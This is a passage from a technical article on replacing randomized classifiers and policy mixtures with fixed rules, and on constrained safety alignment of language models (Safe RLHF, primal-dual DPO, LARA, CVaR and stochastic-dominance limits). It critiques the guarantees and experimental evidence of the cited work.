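The usual method is a weighted vote, which accepts if f(x) is above ½. Cotter and colleagues prove that this changes any rate by at most the average of min{f(x), 1 − f(x)} over the relevant group. The vote therefore works well if the mixture is nearly deterministic. But if f(x) is 0.51 for everyone, the vote accepts everyone, whereas the mixture refuses 49%. In the lender's mixture, B has three-quarters of the weight, so the vote always follows B and the error goes back up from 16% to 18%. A vote over any unequal mixture of two models likewise follows the one with more weight, and a mixture needs only two models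 when one limit binds.

Hashing keeps the rates closer to the original. A hash function turns the applicant's features into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for those features. The rule accepts the applicant if f(x) is at least that number. Applicants whom only B accepts have f(x) = 0.75, so the rule accepts about three-quarters of them. Resubmitting an identical application gives the same decision.

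Cotter and colleagues bound the resulting change in m rates at once. People may first be grouped into clusters that share a hash value. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of hash function, each rate changes by less than

1/(2k) + √[(m/δ) × Σ P(c)² × (1/(2k) + v(c))].

Here k is the number of possible hash values, P(c) is the share of the relevant group in cluster c, and v(c) is the average of f(x)(1 − f(x)) in that cluster. The hash values of any two clusters are independent, so their deviations from the mixture tend to cancel. If each group is spread evenly over 10,000 clusters and k is very large, two rates each change by at most 3.2 percentage points with 95% probability. With 25 clusters, the bound is 63 percentage points.

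A fixed rule cannot split people with identical features. Cotter and colleagues show that if such people make up 10% of applicants and the mixture accepts half of them, then for some choice of labels and loss, replacing the mixture with any fixed rule changes a rate by at least 5 points. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) finds that, in such cases, random classifiers can systematically outperform fixed ones on general measures of performance.

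For mixtures of a few models, Cotter and colleagues also propose variable binning. It splits each cluster into bins whose sizes match the mixing weights and assigns one model to each bin. The lender would use A for a quarter of each cluster and B for the rest, much like the earlier split by the cents in people's incomes.

They tested the methods on mixtures of three to five models, trained to have similar true-positive rates for a protected group and for everyone at four false-positive rates. The table shows the difference, on test data, between each fixed rule's sum of four true-positive rates and the mixture's sum.

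| Data set | Vote | Hashing | Variable binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in US communities | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Law school | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Adult | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Matching business listings | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

On the law school data, the vote also changed a fairness measure by 11 points, compared with 3 for hashing and 2 for variable binning. Variable binning was less reliable in a second task, which required the model's numerical predictions to have similar distributions in both groups. On Wikipedia comments, variable binning changed a fairness measure by 18 points on the test data, compared with 1 for hashing.

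*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* suggests training one more model with the multipliers fixed at their averages, but says this may lower accuracy or slightly violate the constraints. For the lender, this would return A or B, as any single multiplier does. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) instead limits each group's loss. Its method chooses the better answer for common feature combinations where that answer is clear, then fixes the remaining random choices once for each cell of a partition of the inputs. With high probability, no group's loss rises by more than an amount that shrinks as the number of samples grows. Choosing the better answer lowers the loss, so identical features are less of an obstacle here, but that choice could still violate a limit on acceptance rates.

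### Keeping similar people together

Hashing gives identical applications the same answer, but it can give nearly identical ones different answers. A spammer could change the spacing in a message until its hash value is favourable. Larger clusters make this harder but weaken the guarantee on the rates, and people on opposite sides of a cluster boundary can still get different answers.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, study this trade-off using a distance d between people, from 0 to 1. They call a random classifier fair if, for every two people x and x′,

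|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ α × d(x, x′) + β.

Here α limits how quickly the probability of acceptance can change with distance, and β allows a constant extra difference. For a family of fixed rules, the left-hand side is the probability that a randomly chosen rule treats the two people differently.

Ordinary hashing can be almost as unfair as possible by this measure. If f(x) is close to ½ for everyone, hashing gives two people different answers about half the time, however similar they are. Using the same random threshold for everyone fixes this, because the chance of different answers is then exactly |f(x) − f(x′)|. But if f(x) is 0.4 for everyone, this rule accepts everyone with probability 0.4 and otherwise accepts no one. Like a single draw at deployment, it preserves the acceptance rate only in expectation.

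Wu and colleagues combine the two methods. They first use a locality-sensitive hash, which puts two people in different buckets with a probability equal to their distance, and then give each bucket its own random threshold. The chance of different answers is at most

(α + ½) × d(x, x′) + β + ε,

where ε becomes small as the number of possible thresholds grows. With α = 1, β = 0 and 500 thresholds, two people at a distance of 0.05 get different answers at most 7.9% of the time. For any one rule chosen in this way, there is at least a 75% chance that 76% or more of the pairs within that distance get the same answer.

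The rates stay close to the mixture's only if the hash spreads people over many buckets. Someone also has to choose a distance that reflects which people deserve similar treatment, and not every distance has a suitable hash. The mixture itself has to treat similar people similarly, but the lender's f(x) can jump by a quarter or more at the boundary of one of its models. Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for protected groups to future work.

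### Averaging over tasks instead of people

All the fixed rules above are meant to match averages over groups, which guarantees little for any particular member. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, instead average over the many decisions one person faces, such as when a pupil applies to several schools or an internet user sees many targeted adverts.

A person's individual error rate is the chance that the system misjudges them, averaged over classification tasks and over the random draw of a model for each task. The system satisfies average individual fairness if all but a share β of people have an error rate within α of some common value. If that value is 10% and α is 2 percentage points, almost everyone should expect between 8 and 12 errors in 100 tasks. A second version applies to false positives or false negatives instead of all errors.

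The algorithm adapts the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues. It has two constraints for each person in the training data, one to keep their error rate from being too high and one to keep it from being too low. In each round, the constraint player raises or lowers the weights of individual people, and the learner uses those weights to train a separate model for every task. The same sequence of weights can later produce a mixture for a new task.

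The resulting mixtures have an error within 2ν of the best possible under the constraints, where ν is the most either player can still gain. Every person in the training data has an error rate within 3α of the common value. With enough data, this also holds for new tasks and most new people, with a somewhat larger tolerance. The proof requires a very large amount of data because it uses fresh tasks in every round. With 1,000 people and α = ν = 0.05, it requires about 28 million rounds and at least as many tasks.

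A solution always exists, because random guessing gives everyone an error rate of 50%. This also shows that the system can achieve equality by making more mistakes about people who are easy to judge. The models are still randomised, but each task gets a separate draw, so a person's good and bad luck tends to even out over many tasks. The definition gives every task in the average equal weight, so a wrongly refused mortgage counts no more than a badly chosen advert. The definition also offers little protection to someone who faces only one important decision.

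## Average safety limits for agents and language models

An agent makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situations it meets next. Reinforcement learning usually models this as a Markov decision process. The agent observes a state and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. In the constrained version every action also has a cost, and the learner must

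maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ τ.

If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, the expected total cost is the probability of a crash. Suppose a fast policy earns 10 and crashes in 20% of runs, while a careful one earns 6 and never crashes. If the crash probability is capped at 5%, using the fast policy in a quarter of runs and the careful one in the rest earns 7 on average. This is the same problem as the lender's, and the same algorithms solve it.

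### Mixtures of policies

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) adapts the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues by using a reinforcement-learning algorithm as the oracle. The system draws one policy from the resulting mixture before each run and follows it to the end.

The learner has only recordings of an older policy's behaviour, so the constraint player cannot count a new policy's violations and must estimate them by regression. This works only if the recordings cover the states the new policy would visit. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a frozen lake with at most a 10% chance of falling into a hole. The mixture met this cap in every test and did about as well as an agent trained without the cap. In a car-racing game, the mixture broke one of its two limits, on braking, in early rounds but ended within both.

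The theorem supports this less well than it appears to. It allows a violation of 2(C + BG + ω)/B plus estimation errors, where B is the cap on the multipliers, C and G are the largest one-step values of the objective and the constraint costs, and ω is the stopping tolerance. This is at least 2G however large B is, which is 200 percentage points on the frozen lake. The earlier argument, which puts the full multiplier weight B on the worst constraint, gives a bound of (range of the objective + ω)/B instead, which shrinks as B grows.

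Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, allow any requirement that puts the expected measurements in a convex set. After T rounds, their mixture's distance from the set exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most

(B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

Here B bounds the measurements at each step, γ is the discount factor for later steps, ε₀ is the oracle's error, and ε₁ is the measurement error. With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, reducing the first term to 0.01 takes about 100 million rounds, although a round can reuse an earlier policy. In practice, a simulated Mars rover with a 20% cap on hitting rocks met its limits after about 8,000 steps of experience.

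The rover's visits also had to be spread widely over the map. A mixture can satisfy this requirement on average even if each of its policies always follows a single route.

### From a mixture to one stochastic policy

In a Markov decision process, a single stochastic policy can replace the mixture without changing any expected reward or cost. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted as before. Every expected total is a sum of d(s, a) times the reward or cost of that action. As *Double Duality* (2024) notes in a proof, a mixture's long-run quantities are the weighted averages of its policies' quantities. The replacement policy chooses actions in proportion to the mixture's frequencies:

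π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′).

The frequency of visits to a state equals the frequency of starting there plus the flow from other states. For fixed action probabilities, these equations have only one solution, so the new policy has the same visit frequencies as the mixture.

The single policy's action probabilities generally differ from the mixing weights. Suppose policy A goes north, always reaches a junction and takes a shortcut there, while policy B goes south, reaches the junction one time in three and takes a detour. In an equal mixture, A is at the junction in half of all runs and B in a sixth, so to match the mixture, the single policy must take the shortcut on three-quarters of its visits to the junction.

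If going north and taking the shortcut each cost 1, the mixture and the single policy both have an expected cost of 1. But the mixture's total cost is 2 in 50% of runs and 0 in the rest, while the single policy's is 2 in 37.5%, 1 in 25% and 0 in 37.5%. Converting the mixture to a single policy preserves averages but can change how often a run has a high total cost.

It also requires the frequency of every state, which nobody can tabulate for a car whose input is raw images. For such cases, Le and colleagues suggest choosing the single policy with the best estimated costs, but that policy lacks the mixture's guarantee.

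### A language model is already a distribution

A language model gives each prompt x a distribution π(y | x) over responses y, so it is a stochastic policy for runs of one step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training raises the expected reward. Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023, which adds a learned cost c(x, y) for harmfulness and aims to

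maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this as the standard constrained objective.

Over all possible distributions, the problem is convex. The expected reward and cost are linear in π, and averaging two policies' probabilities gives another policy, so a mixture that draws a model for each response adds nothing new. The KL penalty is strictly convex, which makes the optimum unique. For a multiplier λ, the best policy is

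π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β).

The randomness also gives rates a useful gradient. The probability of a harmful response is the sum of π(y | x) over all harmful responses y, and it changes smoothly with the model's parameters even if each response is either harmful or not.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two responses. The helpful response has a reward of 1 and exceeds the safety limit by 0.7, while the other has a reward of 0 and is 0.3 below the limit. To meet the limit on average, the model may give the helpful response at most 30% of the time. The reference model gives it exactly 30% of the time. The example sets β to 0.05.

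| Multiplier | Helpful response, with KL penalty | Helpful response, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 76% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 30% | any share |
| 1.1 | 5% | 0% |

Without the penalty, the best response jumps at a multiplier of 1, as the lender's did at 0.4. The penalty smooths the jump, much as the entropy term of Chzhen and colleagues does, so one multiplier identifies the compliant policy.

The argument fails for network parameters. If a single parameter θ sets the log-odds of a harmful response, θ = −2 gives a probability of 12% and θ = 10 gives almost 100%. These average 56%, but the midpoint θ = 4 gives 98%, so expected cost is not convex even in this one-parameter model. A large network may also be unable to represent the ideal policy.

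### Training from preference pairs

In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) avoid training separate reward and cost models by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons. This is possible because the formula for the best policy expresses a response's reward through the ratio of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. They first train one model on helpfulness comparisons, then use its implied rewards to train a second model on harmfulness comparisons at the current multiplier.

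The algorithm covered by the theorem repeats the second stage K times. After each repetition, annotators repeatedly label sampled responses as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm uses the estimated cost to update the multiplier. The output is a uniform draw from the K policies. Apart from terms for estimation error, its constraint violation and its shortfall from the best objective value both shrink as 1/√K. The theorem assumes a margin, bounded rewards and costs, and comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores.

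For a real language model, the estimation terms are enormous unless the data cover the relevant responses extremely well, because they contain the square root of the number of possible prompt–response pairs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ responses of ten tokens. The estimated cost of a response is also infinite whenever all the annotators agree, because it is the log-odds of the share of "unsafe" labels.

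The experiments used a simpler procedure. One version kept the multiplier fixed at a value from 1 to 4. Another adapted it for 20 training steps, using a learned cost model instead of annotators. On a safety test set, fixed multipliers from 2 to 4 beat most competing methods but not the original Safe RLHF model. The evidence that adapting the multiplier helps is less clear. The text reports a large improvement, but in the tables a fixed multiplier of 3 has a lower average cost and a higher reward than three of the four adaptive runs.

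### Making the last iterate settle

Organisations deploy one trained model, usually the last, but ordinary multiplier methods give guarantees only for the average of the iterates. Li and colleagues show why the last iterate may be poor. In a game whose payoff is linear in each player's choice, simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from the equilibrium.

Their remedy is for each player to anticipate the next gradient. The multiplier update uses 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, where gₜ is the current gradient. If the violation falls from 0.10 to 0.06, the update treats it as 0.02, so the multiplier rises more slowly as the model approaches the limit. The damped multiplier update described at the start works similarly.

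For unrestricted distributions, the policy and multiplier converge geometrically to the optimum. The theorem assumes a margin, bounded rewards, and a reference model that gives every response at least some minimum probability. For networks, a corollary guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. If the distance measure shrinks by 1% a round, the remaining error can be up to 200 times the corollary's per-round error term.

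The comparisons favour the new method because they use large step sizes. In the two-response example, ordinary simultaneous updates oscillated with step sizes of 0.6. The KL penalty damps the oscillation, and a linear approximation near the optimum shows that these updates settle for steps below about 0.24. In the test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues deliberately chose steps large enough to make ordinary training unstable. The new method's higher average helpfulness and safety scores in that test are evidence that it is robust to poor settings, not that it outperforms well-tuned training.

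### Reweighting a frozen model

A system can also enforce the limit without changing the model. LARA, a method from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, uses the formula for π_λ to reduce the problem to one number. It finds the multiplier that minimises

β × E[log E_ref exp((r − λc)/β)] + λτ,

where the inner average is over the reference model's responses. This function is convex, with a slope of τ minus the expected cost of π_λ, so a binary search finds the right value. The system then samples several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

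They calibrated the multiplier on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each and chose a cautious value from the upper end of its estimated range. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Cap on average cost | Multiplier | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
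| −5.00 | no solution | |

The measured costs follow the cap closely. The multiplier rises steeply as the margin approaches zero, because the system can only choose among responses the frozen model already produces.

The evidence for compliance comes from these measurements, because the theoretical result on expected cost applies to random draws from π_λ, whereas the system always returns the highest-scoring of its 20 samples. The bound on the multiplier's error is also very loose. Its term for using 20 responses per prompt is about 345 when the bounds on reward and cost, the largest multiplier and β are all 1. Chittepu and colleagues describe the multiplier as a heuristic when it is used with methods that adjust probabilities token by token.

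### The cost model is a surrogate

All three methods limit a learned score. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how Safe RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons between responses and a safe or unsafe label for each response. The labels push the cost c towards the log-odds that people would call a response unsafe. On that scale, a cost of 0 means a 50% chance that they would, and a cost of −4 means a 1.8% chance.

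Averaging log-odds has the same weakness as surrogates that replace a decision with its score. If the log-odds of being unsafe are −10 for 70% of responses and +10 for the other 30%, the average is −4, even though that 30% is nearly certain to be unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". Averaging the predicted probabilities instead would give about 30% and reveal the problem.

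A good average of predicted probabilities is weak evidence of safety if the predictions are wrong, and no theorem here bounds the gap between learned cost and real harm. Optimisation tends to widen that gap by favouring responses whose cost the model underestimates. If 20 responses have the same true cost and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the response with the lowest estimate will look, on average, about 1.9 units safer than it is. High-confidence tests on new prompts can bound the sampling error in the average score, but not the model's error in estimating harm.

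A cap may not carry over from one cost model to another. Du and colleagues trained with one cost model and evaluated with another.

| Cap in training | Average cost by the second model | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | 3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

The order is as expected, but the levels differ greatly from the caps. Raising the cap by 0.005 also changed the reward by almost 6 points, which suggests that these short training runs were unstable.

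In the LARA experiments, the learned scores changed with the multiplier as intended, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini conflates the two qualities, so its ratings are not evidence against the method. That is plausible, but it leaves no independent evidence that the safety limit was met.

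### What a cap on average harm allows

A limit on average harm can allow severe harm on some prompts, even if harm is scored perfectly. Suppose harm ranges from 0 to 1 and the average is capped at 0.01. A system that does full harm on 1% of prompts and none on the rest meets the cap, as does one that does 0.01 of harm on every prompt. With a million prompts a day, the first system produces 10,000 fully harmful responses. If 1% of prompts ask for dangerous help, it could comply with all of them and still meet the cap.

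The guarantee also depends on who uses the system. If the share of dangerous prompts rises to 10%, the average harm rises to 0.10 even if the model stays the same. As described earlier, a determined user can also keep asking a random policy until it gives a harmful response, and a single draw at deployment could give every user a harmful model.

### Limits on prompts, probabilities and tails

Other limits rule out some of these cases. The table shows how each limit applies to the system that does full harm on 1% of prompts, and whether a compliant mixture can include a policy that breaks the limit. The mixture redraws its policy for each response.

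| Limit | Full harm on 1% of prompts | Violating policy in a compliant mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm at most 0.01 | passes | possible |
| Average harm at most 0.01 on each prompt | fails | possible |
| No harmful response | fails | impossible |
| Harmful responses on at most 1% of prompts | passes | possible |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of cases at most 0.01 | fails | possible, with a very small weight |

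A separate limit for each prompt prevents harmless conversations from offsetting dangerous ones. Each limit is still linear in the response probabilities, so randomising between a helpful answer and a refusal can still be useful. But this approach requires one constraint, and potentially one multiplier, for every prompt, and the model must also comply on prompts that were not in the training data.

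Forbidding every harmful response removes the benefit of mixing, because one model that breaks this rule makes the whole mixture break it, however small that model's nonzero weight. Du and colleagues note that the strict rule is hard to solve for with neural networks and, like most researchers, limit average harm instead. The usual models give every response some probability, so strict compliance requires an output filter. The filter depends entirely on the accuracy of the harm score, and blocks responses to safe requests when the score is too high.

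A limit on the probability of harm is a rate constraint, so mixtures work exactly as they did for the lender. The limit prevents safety compensation, but it counts a mild harm just above the threshold the same as a catastrophe. For an agent, the limit may apply to the total cost of a whole run. Converting a mixture into one stochastic policy can then violate the limit, as the junction example shows.

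The last row is a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm in the worst share of cases. The system that causes full harm on 1% of prompts has an average harm of 0.2 over its worst 5% of cases. A policy that always causes full harm could have a weight of 1% under the average limit, but only 0.05% under the CVaR limit.

Mixing two compliant policies can break a CVaR limit. Suppose the limit on the worst 10% of cases is 0.5. One policy always does harm of 0.5, and the other does full harm 5% of the time and none otherwise. Both just comply, but in an equal mixture the worst 10% of cases have an average harm of 0.625. The earlier algorithms therefore need a change. CVaR is the lowest value, over all thresholds t, of

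t + E[max(0, cost − t)] / (share of worst cases).

For a fixed threshold t, this is linear in the mixing weights, so the learner can solve the usual game at several thresholds and keep the best result.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, which compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any quantile. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, is equivalent to one rate constraint for every possible cost threshold, so mixtures of compliant policies also comply.

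RAD trains on a weaker constraint, which adds up the improvements over all quantiles, ignores quantiles where the new model is worse, and requires the total to reach a set amount. If the reference cost is always 0, a model with a cost of −20 in 99% of cases and +100 in the rest has a total improvement of 19.8, enough to pass the required 10. The proof that tail risk falls by the required amount holds only if the ignored part is zero. Chittepu and colleagues say that it typically approaches zero during training.

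They tested RAD on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Their learned cost model classified 97% of responses as safe for the version of RAD weighted towards CVaR, and 93% for Safe RLHF. However, this RAD version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and usually lost to it on helpfulness. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini chose this version in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 25%, a difference well within the variation between runs. It chose a version with a more gradual weighting in 30% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 21%, and that version was about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

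Checking a tail limit also takes far more data than checking an average. In a sample of 10,000 responses, only 100 fall in the worst 1%. To show with 95% confidence that a severe harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, a tester needs about 30,000 independent responses with no such harm, all to prompts drawn from those the system will face in use.
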